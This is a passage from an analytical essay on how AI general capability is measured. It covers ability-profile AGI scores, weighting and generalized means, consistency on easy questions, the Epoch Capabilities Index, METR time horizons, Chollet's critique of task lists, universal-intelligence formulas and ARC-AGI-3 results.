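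Each ability can earn at most ten points, so GPT-5 gets as much credit for school and college mathematics as it would for solving a Millennium Prize problem. This cap suits a measure of breadth because it limits how much a superhuman strength can make up for weakness elsewhere.

Long-term memory storage is the largest gap and is hard to grade. A system that writes notes to a file and searches them the next day could pass many of the memory tests. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that looking up documents is no substitute for memory built up through experience. But people keep notes too. Graders who reject the workaround are judging how the system remembers as well as whether it does, and their decision can change the score by up to ten points.

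The human baseline is also higher than the level of a typical educated adult, because a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the battery. One of the sample problems is an improper integral, which many college graduates could no longer solve. An AI system could therefore match the typical educated adult overall before it reached 100%.

### How much the weights matter

Hendrycks and colleagues give each ability the same weight to prioritize breadth, and accept that other weights could be reasonable. The choice of weights affects how far GPT-5 seems to be from AGI, but not its ranking relative to GPT-4, because GPT-5 did at least as well on all ten abilities.

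For example, three of the ten abilities are kinds of memory. Combining them into one ability and giving the resulting eight equal weight would raise GPT-5's score to 65%. Combining general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics into one "academic" ability instead would give it 47%. The score depends on how the abilities are grouped, even when the test results are the same. Counting the tasks in an economy has the same weakness.

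Equal weights also make speed as important as reasoning. GPT-5 lost seven points on speed, largely because it was slow with images and sound. That slowness would matter a lot in a live conversation but hardly at all in overnight data analysis.

The weights stop mattering at 100%, as they do with a milestone of "every task", but they would affect a forecast of when AI will reach 90%.

### Whether human tests work on machines

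A more basic objection is that tests designed for people may not measure the same abilities in machines. Factor analysis groups abilities by how scores vary from person to person, and scores may vary differently among machines. Hardly anyone without severe amnesia would get full marks in mathematics and zero for remembering the previous day, but a machine might. Individual tests may also measure something different in a machine. Remembering a list of nonsense words strains a person's attention, but a language model usually still has the list in its input.

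Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so a definition of human-level AI has to start from human abilities. They also test narrow abilities separately, to make it harder for a system's strengths to mask its weaknesses. They recommend rewording questions or using similar new ones to guard against developers training on the tests. They usually treat success on any one dataset as necessary but not sufficient for mastering a task.

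These are good reasons to use the theory as a checklist of what to test, but less convincing reasons to think that ten points in working memory mean the same thing for a machine as for a person. One could check this by seeing whether the scores predict how well a system does at something else, such as a job. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation. That is a reasonable limit on their claim, but it leaves open whether the score is valid.

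### Two profiles with the same average

Suppose one system scores 80 out of 100 on each of ten abilities, while another scores 100 on eight of them and 0 on the other two. Both average 80. The geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root, tells them apart:

(80<sup>10</sup>)<sup>1/10</sup> = 80

(100<sup>8</sup> × 0<sup>2</sup>)<sup>1/10</sup> = 0

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem, comparing intelligence to an engine held back by its weakest parts. They warn that a system with a 90% AGI score but no long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia. A simple sum poorly reflects such limits, so they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

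*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes changing the formula instead. It uses the generalized mean, in which a parameter *p* controls how much one score can make up for another:

*M<sub>p</sub>* = ((1/*n*) Σ *x<sub>i</sub><sup>p</sup>*)<sup>1/*p*</sup>

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. The table shows the results for the two invented profiles and the AGI scores at three values of *p*.

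| Profile | Ordinary average (*p* = 1) | *p* = ½ | Geometric mean (*p* → 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten abilities at 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Eight at 100, two at 0 | 80 | 64 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 57 | 49 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 15 | 0 |

The geometric mean penalizes zeros too heavily to be useful here. It gives GPT-4 and GPT-5 the same score of 0, although GPT-5 is clearly better. It is also too sensitive to small changes near zero. If GPT-5 had earned 1% of the available points for memory storage instead of none, its geometric mean would have jumped from 0 to 39. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* favors a score that summarizes results across a range of values of *p*, which is more stable but harder to interpret.

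#### When a strength should offset a weakness

The right formula depends on how many abilities a typical task needs. If each task needs only one, a system missing two abilities can't do a fifth of the tasks, and the ordinary average describes it well. But many tasks need several. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of understanding a film, which takes hearing, vision and working memory.

Suppose a system that scores 80 on an ability has an 80% chance of handling a task's demands on that ability, independently of the others. Suppose also that each task draws on a random set of the ten abilities.

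| Abilities each task needs | Ten at 80 | Eight at 100, two at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 62% |
| 3 | 51% | 47% |
| 5 | 33% | 22% |
| 10 | 11% | 0% |

A system with uneven abilities does only slightly worse than an even one on tasks that need two or three abilities, but much worse on tasks that need five or more. In practice, the uneven system may be better for simple tasks because its failures are predictable. An employer can give it the work it always gets right and leave the rest to people, whereas someone has to check everything the even system does.

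It also matters which ability is missing. A deaf historian might score zero on auditory processing, and the geometric mean would then give the historian an absurd overall score of zero. Someone who can't form new memories might also score zero on one ability, but would have far more trouble holding a job without help. A generalized mean can penalize unevenness, but it always counts these two zeros the same way. To judge how serious a gap is, a reader needs the full profile of scores and some idea of what the system is for.

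### Right once or right every time

An average can also hide failures within a single ability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, and those within a family share the same logic but differ in their details. The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a family counted only if a model got all four questions right four times each, these models averaged 85.8%.

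Each model answered every question six times. From the number of correct answers, *c*, the team worked out the chance that four of the six answers, picked at random, would all be right:

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(*c*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from *c*. If a model got a question right five times out of six, its accuracy on that question was 83%, but the chance that four answers drawn from those six are all correct is 5/15, or one in three. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the score for the family.

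If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time:

0.97<sup>16</sup> ≈ 0.61

The real figure is much higher because the errors cluster. Averaged across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, although they rarely failed the other three. So a high average can hide both unreliability and a few specific things that a model consistently gets wrong.

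The stricter measure also separates models that otherwise look similar. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but 29.4 points behind when models had to be right on every try.

This is good evidence that averages hide failures, but weak evidence that AI falls short of people. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had caused at least one error in a panel of earlier models, so current models would presumably fail less often on ordinary questions. People answered the original question in each family correctly 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models, even though the team had dropped any family whose original question fewer than three of four people solved. The team did not test people for consistency, but if a person's errors were independent, someone with 90.8% accuracy would have only about a 21% chance of giving 16 correct answers in a row.

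### A scale with no human level

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses a different problem, the difficulty of comparing models released years apart. A test that separated the models of 2023 can't distinguish between new models once they all get nearly full marks, and many new models are never run on the old tests. As of June 2026, Epoch AI's index combined 41 benchmarks into one scale to make these comparisons possible.

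It relies on item response theory, which educators developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI estimates a capability *C<sub>m</sub>* for each model and a difficulty *D<sub>b</sub>* for each benchmark. Each benchmark also has a slope, *a<sub>b</sub>*, which controls how quickly scores rise with capability. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is then

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a<sub>b</sub>*(*C<sub>m</sub>* − *D<sub>b</sub>*)</sup>)

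A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The fitting procedure estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all the known scores together. Scores from models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one show how much harder the new one is, which puts both benchmarks on a single scale.

If all the slopes are the same, this becomes the Rasch model, to which *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook, gives special status among theories of measurement. In that model, the gap between two test-takers doesn't depend on which test they take. Epoch AI lets the slopes differ because some benchmarks separate models more sharply than others. This fits the scores more closely, but it makes the gap between two models depend partly on which benchmarks they take.

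The formula doesn't define which score counts as human level. Only the difference between capability and difficulty matters, so adding 1,000 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Doubling all these values and halving every slope would also leave the predictions unchanged. Someone therefore has to fix two points on the scale, as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* assigns 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5 at its medium setting.

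Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score the following week. Fable 5.2 scored 24 points above GPT-5, a larger gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Its score is 16% higher than GPT-5's, but that doesn't mean it is 16% more capable, because zero on this scale doesn't mean no ability.

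Epoch AI calls an ECI value "an abstract number" on its own, and publishes curves that convert it into expected benchmark scores. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet should score 12%, GPT-5 50% and Fable 5.2 92%. A model 20 ECI points above Fable 5.2 would score only seven percentage points higher, because Fable 5.2 is already close to the maximum score.

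#### Why people don't fit easily on the scale

Giving people the same benchmarks as models produces a separate human level on the index for each test. If experts average 70% on a test, their level on it is the ECI value at which a model is expected to score 70%. The levels from different tests agree only if people and models find the same things hard.

*Humanity's First Exam* suggests that people and models don't find the same questions difficult. People were least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic questions and most accurate on vision, while models showed the reverse. Across 19 types of question, Kelly and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy, so the types that were easier for people tended to be harder for models. The team had chosen questions to make models fail, which may exaggerate the reversal. Still, a single order of difficulty can't be right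 for both groups if their results differ this much, and a "human" value on the index would depend heavily on which benchmarks went into it.

The choice of benchmarks also affects comparisons between models. An index with more programming tests will favor models that are good at programming. When Epoch AI introduced its index, it said it planned to let users who disagreed with its choice of benchmarks pick their own subset. That fairly answers the charge that the weights are arbitrary, but users who pick different subsets will no longer have a common score.

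Models with nearly equal scores on the index can differ a good deal on individual tests, so the index is little help to an employer choosing between them. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are tied on the index, but Hong found that Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more on Epoch AI's own work tasks. On *Humanity's First Exam*, Astra answered everything correctly in 92.4% of the question families, compared with 73.7% for Fable 5.2.

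### Human working time as the unit

METR's time horizon, whose growth the LEAP panel underestimated in spring 2026, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon refers to the person's working time, not the agent's, and the agent is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes.

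To calculate the horizon, METR has skilled professionals attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each agent on the same tasks several times and fits a logistic curve to the results, using the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. One way to write the curve is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This has the same form as item response theory, with the logarithm of *h* as the agent's ability and the logarithm of *t* as the task's difficulty. The difference is that METR measures difficulty with a stopwatch, where Epoch AI infers it from how models score.

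Setting *P* to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

*h*<sub>80</sub> = *h* × 4<sup>−1/*β*</sup>

If *β* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and if *β* is 0.5, it is a sixteenth. A time horizon is therefore incomplete without its success rate. METR does not report a 99% horizon because doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

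When a model has a 50% success rate at a given task length, its success rate can still vary widely between tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. As with the exam families, much of the failure rate comes from particular tasks that the model can't do.

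#### Few long tasks, wide intervals

Long tasks are expensive to build and time, so there are few of them, and the estimates are least certain for the best models. *How to game the METR plot* objected that METR had only 14 tasks in the range from one to four hours, which leading models were progressing through in 2025. If a model's true success rate is 50%, the standard error on 14 tasks is about 13 percentage points, so one or two lucky results could noticeably change its apparent progress. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31.

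The new tasks were soon too easy as well. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The statistical model also adds some uncertainty. In a March note on the model's assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that capping task lengths at eight hours would lower the 50% horizons by 10–15%, which is small compared with the confidence interval for Opus 4.6.

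METR therefore added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours at 50% success on the new tasks with checkable answers, up from about one hour in March 2025. It puts the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months. In January, Cotra guessed 24 hours for the end of 2026, but decided in March that this was much too low. The 27-hour figure, from November, is close to the January guess, but the tasks are harder, so it doesn't show that Cotra was wrong in March.

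#### Why a software horizon isn't a horizon for all work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that people share METR's results as if they showed that AI will soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR itself rejects that reading. Most of its tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in software is 27 hours, a horizon one hundredth as long in another field would be about 16 minutes.

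The human times also come from people who are new to the project. An employee who knows the code and the customers may finish the same job much faster, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't cover eight hours of that employee's normal work. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their success rates drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

AI progress may be uneven across fields. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted these fields, which suit reinforcement learning (training a model through feedback on its attempts) because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks that a computer can't check.

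METR's November tests included some tasks that are hard to score. Kinniment and colleagues report that models were improving on these tasks but were still weak at some of them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Either result would be hard to express as a time horizon, because a model that spends longer on a poorly chosen evaluation doesn't necessarily get closer to a good one.

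Even within software, no particular time horizon marks human level. People can finish projects that take years, but the professionals whose completion times METR uses to measure task length sometimes fail at tasks that take hours. A forecaster could set a clear milestone for software, such as a month of work at 80% success, but it would indicate general capability only to the extent that progress in software tracks progress in everything else.

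## Whether any set of tasks can capture general capability

Time horizons, composite scores and samples of work all depend on particular tasks. Some researchers doubt that any set of tasks, however well chosen, could show that a machine is generally capable. When AGI Society compared OpenAI's Astra model with the tests that researchers had proposed since Turing, it noted that the field has no generally accepted test of AGI. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, makes the fullest case against relying on known tasks. In outline, the argument is:

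1. General capability includes handling tasks that nobody foresaw.
2. Any list of tasks is finite, and developers know what is on it.
3. Developers can prepare a system for tasks they know about without making it better at anything else.
4. So a system can pass the list without being generally capable, and passing doesn't show that it is.

Passing a list of tasks could still be strong evidence of general capability if narrow systems rarely passed. Suppose a general system always passes. A pass then doubles the odds that a system is general if half of all narrow systems also pass, and multiplies those odds by 100 if only one narrow system in a hundred does. The strength of the evidence therefore depends largely on how easily developers can get a narrow system to pass.

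### Tasks that nobody foresaw

Definitions of AI differ on whether machines must handle unfamiliar tasks. In 1968 Minsky defined the field as the science of making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. John McCarthy, another of its founders, cared more about generality. A later paraphrase of his view describes machines doing tasks they "have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". Chollet sides with McCarthy, but grants that skill at a task is the right thing to measure if the machine is meant to do only that task.

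Minsky's definition may not be sufficient for a forecast about jobs, because most jobs include small surprises. One of Chollet's examples is a household robot that has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen, and no developer can plan for every kitchen. A machine that could handle only the situations its developers had foreseen would also do a nurse's job poorly.

People can't handle every unfamiliar task. Chollet points out that they are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map but do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest. They can pack shapes in two dimensions, struggle in three and can't do it in four. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". In her view, different problems need different abilities, and some of these conflict. Young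 children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly.

The premise therefore needs a limit. For human-level AI, general capability includes unforeseen tasks only of the kind that people can learn to do. Gopnik's objection doesn't count against this narrower claim, because the claim doesn't require a single ability that solves every problem.

### What chess showed about preparation

In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon expected a successful chess machine to get to the core of human thought. Newell later listed the abilities people need for chess, including planning, evaluation, memory and several kinds of learning, and the assumption was that a machine would need them too. According to Chollet, a machine can play chess without them. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by searching through possible moves, and the project taught researchers how to build a machine that plays chess but little,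 if anything, about human thought.

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter suggest that if the rules of chess were changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it. Kasparov could learn the new game with the same ability that had made him good at chess, whereas Deep Blue contained only the results of its engineers' ability to learn.

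Developers can also prepare a system with training data instead of hand-written rules, but the skill it learns can still be narrow. OpenAI Five trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Chollet reports that when OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

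A more recent case involves Chollet's own tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the test-taker sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that it gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think puzzles with numbers in place of colors. The prompt didn't include the test's name or the color each number stood for, but the model still used the right colors in its reasoning. The foundation concludes that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training, and believes that leading models have practiced heavily on such puzzles, whether or not anyone intended it. The colors are good evidence that the model knew the format, but they don't show how much of its score came from practice.

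Chess and Dota 2 show that developers can prepare a system for one task without making it generally capable, and the argument depends only on this being possible. But preparation may not always be this narrow. Training on mathematics, for example, may make a model better at other kinds of reasoning, so a high score on a test that a developer trained for doesn't prove that a system is either general or narrow.

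### Human exams, hidden tasks and longer lists

Chollet gives a reason to ask more of a machine than of people, who qualify as drivers and lawyers by passing finite tests with a published syllabus. He argues that a person's score is better evidence of general ability because of how people acquire skills. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it, and that ability will work elsewhere. A machine that plays equally well need not have learned the game that way, so its score doesn't show that it can learn other things.

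This answer is convincing, but it changes the objection to task lists. If finite tests work for people, the trouble with a list must be that developers know what is on it and outsiders don't know how the system produced its answers, not that the list is finite. Knowing more about the system would therefore help. *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* describes experiments in which people see one example of an agent's behavior and have to estimate from its algorithm how well it would do on other tasks. Someone who could inspect Deep Blue's program would not have expected it to play anything but chess.

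Testers can also keep the tasks secret, so that developers don't know the list. Metaculus once considered an annual contest for the most general AI systems, with new tasks each year that developers would not see beforehand. But secrecy helps little if the hidden tasks resemble public ones. Some video-game tests use levels that the system has never seen, but developers can use the program that generates them to make as many practice levels as they like. The official ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles were also private, and the ARC Prize Foundation now thinks that hidden tasks have to differ in kind from anything public.

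Random sampling doesn't solve this problem, because it can't include tasks that nobody has thought of. The nearest substitute is asking inventive people to write new ones, but the tasks they write depend on who they are.

Another reply is that a long and varied list would be too expensive to prepare for item by item. Chollet rejects this, arguing that a test with more known tasks still measures skill at known tasks. His objection seems too strong. Suppose a narrow system for one task costs $1 million and a general system costs $10 billion. Narrow systems would cost $4 million for the four items in the Metaculus question on weakly general AI and $39 million for the 39 tasks in the AI Impacts survey. For a list of more than 10,000 tasks, the general system would cost less.

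A conversation test amounts to a very long list of possible tasks. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that stores a reply for every conversation it could have. If a judge could say any of 1,000 sensible things at each of 50 turns, the machine would need replies for 1,000<sup>50</sup>, or 10<sup>150</sup>, conversations, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Blockhead shows that passing a test doesn't logically require intelligence, but also that nobody could pass a long enough conversation by preparing each answer separately. Developers can still prepare for whole types of question at once, so a long conversation gives only partial protection against preparation.

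### Reward in every computable environment

Instead of improving the list, some researchers have tried to define generality directly. Legg and Hutter collected dozens of definitions of intelligence and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then made the range as wide as they could:

Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ*∈*E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>*

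- *π* is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions on the basis of what has happened so far.
- *μ* is an environment, such as a game, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>* is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
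- *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment.

The set *E* is infinite, so the environments can't all have equal weight. The factor 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> gives simpler environments more weight, and each extra bit of description halves the weight. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence. An agent that follows this principle will do well, on average, if simpler environments count for more.

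Deep Blue gets a very low score. Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest description of chess takes 1,000 bits and that of a simple guessing game takes 10. Playing chess perfectly then adds about 10<sup>−301</sup> to an agent's score, while earning a tenth of the reward in the guessing game adds about 0.0001. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward, chooses the best one 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. The basic learner scores higher because it can exploit some pattern in a great many environments.

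No developer can prepare a system for every item in *E*, so the formula avoids the argument against lists. But nobody can calculate it, because it depends on the shortest program that describes each environment. Confirming that a program is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter one, and no general method can identify which of those run forever. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes a practical test hard to build. Any real test would use a finite sample of environments, so developers could again prepare systems for the items on it.

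The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the aim of relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter regard the difference between reasonable languages as small, but a 20-bit difference changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

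The more serious difficulty for forecasting human-level AI is that simple environments count for so much in this measure. A hospital ward would take an enormously long program to describe, so being an excellent nurse would add almost nothing to the score. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms. A system could match the human score and still be unable to do most human work.

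### Generality as reliability up to a level of difficulty

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) separate how much an agent can do from how evenly it performs across tasks. They call an agent fully general if it can do all tasks up to some level of difficulty. By this definition, a limited assistant that reliably does every simple task is more general than one that excels in only one field.

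Neither an agent's average score nor the variation between its scores can show this difference. In one of the team's examples, two agents each answer 62.5% of 24 questions correctly. The first gets similar scores on all six tasks, but it gets every question on one subject wrong, including the easy ones. The second fails two tasks completely, but it answers easy questions consistently well and fails as they get harder. The second agent is therefore more general, even though its uneven scores make it look more specialized.

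To measure this, let *ψ*(*h*) be the share of tasks at difficulty *h* that an agent can do. Its capability is the area under that curve:

Ψ = ∫ *ψ*(*h*) d*h*

Its spread depends on how far its successes extend beyond the easiest tasks that would give it the same capability:

*S* = √(2 ∫ *h* *ψ*(*h*) d*h* − Ψ²)

Generality is 1/*S*. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10, with equally many tasks at each level. Three invented agents can each do half of the tasks:

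| What the agent can do | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to difficulty 5, nothing harder | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Half of the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Nothing up to difficulty 5, everything harder | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to a test in which 48 people and 12 computer programs had to continue or complete series of letters. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series of the kind they were built for but missed easy ones that followed other patterns. On a different test, simple learning programs were more general than people of similar capability.

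The result depends on how difficulty is measured. Kelly and colleagues found that the types of question people find easier tend to be harder for models. A model can therefore look patchy when tasks are ranked by their difficulty for people, but quite general when they are ranked by their difficulty for models. The human ranking seems the natural choice for a milestone about human-level AI, since an employer will expect a system that can do a difficult task to manage the easy ones too.

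This measure doesn't answer the argument about unforeseen tasks. It describes how an agent's successes are spread across the questions in a test, and a developer can prepare a system for all the easy questions. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say the formulas could also apply to learning new skills, but their experiments cover only skills the agents already had.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

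Chollet puts learning at the center of the definition. Intelligence, on this account, is how efficiently a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills, across some range of tasks. In simplified notation, the formula is

*I* = average over tasks of [ *ω* *θ* Σ<sub>*C*</sub> *p<sub>C</sub>* *G* / (*P* + *E*) ]

Here *θ* is the skill that counts as success at a task and *ω* is the value of reaching it. *C* is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and *p<sub>C</sub>* is the probability of that course. The rest of the formula measures efficiency:

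- *P*, for priors, is the share of the solution that the system contains before training starts.
- *E*, for experience, is the amount of relevant new information it receives during training.
- *G*, for generalization difficulty, is the share of the solution that the system still has to work out, given its starting state and the simplest program that handles its training examples.

The simplest program may not be enough. Suppose a system has to label points on a line and learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero". If the next point is −0.1 and the right answer is "true", that rule fails. A program that stores both points and copies the answer of the nearest one would succeed, although it is longer.

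Now suppose that two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5, and that both receive experience of 0.4. If one started with priors of 0.1 and the other with 0.6, their ratios are

0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1 and 0.5 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.5

The system that started with less gets twice the credit. Deep Blue would get almost no credit for chess, because its engineers built nearly the whole solution into it and left it hardly anything to generalize.

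Chollet doesn't present this as the one true definition, and he restricts it to tasks that matter to people. He rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt at a single scale for all possible minds. Their measures share a weakness because both depend on the lengths of shortest programs, which nobody can calculate exactly.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole concept reduces to it. A more practical objection for forecasting is that a system trained on a vast amount of data until it could do every existing job might score poorly on efficiency and still transform the economy, although efficiency would matter again as soon as the jobs changed.

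### ARC-AGI-3 and Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is an attempt to turn Chollet's definition into a test that people and machines can take. It has 135 small games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, rules or goal. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that the designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols so that players need only basic ideas such as objects, shapes and gravity.

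The designers also tried to make every game new. They treated two games as too similar if one program could play both and was less than half as long as two separate programs. They made the private games different from the public ones. They also checked that random moves would almost never complete a level after the introductory one.

The score measures how many actions a player needs, including those spent on working out the rules. If a good human player completes a level in *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, the AI earns

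(*h*/*a*)²

up to a small bonus for beating the human. An AI that takes twice as many actions gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. It accurately describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, but that doesn't mean a typical person can solve all of them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

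When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports similar scores for the next two leading models, 0.43% and 0.18%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% by July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on private games in the standard setup and 99.9% with its reasoning state preserved.

#### Which of Astra's scores to use

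OpenAI had found in July that its models did badly partly because the standard setup discarded their private reasoning after every action, so they had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized long histories instead of cutting them off, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI stood to benefit from that conclusion, but ARC Prize then found an even larger effect in its own tests of Astra. Preserving Astra's reasoning state raised its score from 17.5% to 98% at the lowest setting that allowed reasoning.

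ARC Prize defends the standard setup because it treats every company's model alike, and thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed in it. But human testers didn't lose their train of thought after each move, so the 99.9% result seems fairer for comparing Astra with people. The 62.7% result is still useful because it shows how much Astra's ability to learn a game depends on how a developer connects it to the game.

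Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This result also comes from the setup that preserved reasoning, at the highest effort setting. The human median covers only people who completed the level, so on the hardest levels Astra was compared with the more successful players. Once leading models understand how a game works, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

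#### What the result leaves open

Astra's result is the strongest evidence so far against the claim that AI can only do tasks for which someone has prepared it. The games were private, which rules out memorized solutions, and the standard test gave the model no instructions about them. However, the format had been public since a preview competition in July 2025, and training on many similar games could have helped the model practice exploring colored grids. The designers worried about this kind of preparation.

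ARC-AGI-3 also measures only part of what Chollet's formula requires. Its score is based on what a player does in the game, without adjusting for what the player learned beforehand, so a model trained on much of the internet gets the same score as one trained on far less if they play equally well. The score also leaves out computing costs. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while a human tester cost about $13 for each game attempted, before bonuses.

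ARC Prize had warned from the start that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and repeated this after Astra's result. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is more complex and open-ended. The organizers are now considering how to test open-ended innovation.

The test designers have introduced new tests without changing their definition of AGI, which is the ability to learn any skill a human can as efficiently as a human can. They use each test to look for something that people can still learn more easily than machines, so no single test in the series could ever confirm that AGI has arrived.

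### Whether a few tests can stand for many

The argument against lists would be much weaker if performance on different tasks rose and fell together, because a few tests could then stand for many others, including ones nobody had written. Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman attributed this to a single underlying factor, which he called *g*, for general intelligence.

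Researchers have looked for the same pattern in AI. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites a paper in the journal *Intelligence* that reports evidence that the capabilities of language models are interrelated. The paper's title leaves open whether this indicates "artificial general intelligence or achievement". Epoch AI's capabilities index also relies on scores being correlated.

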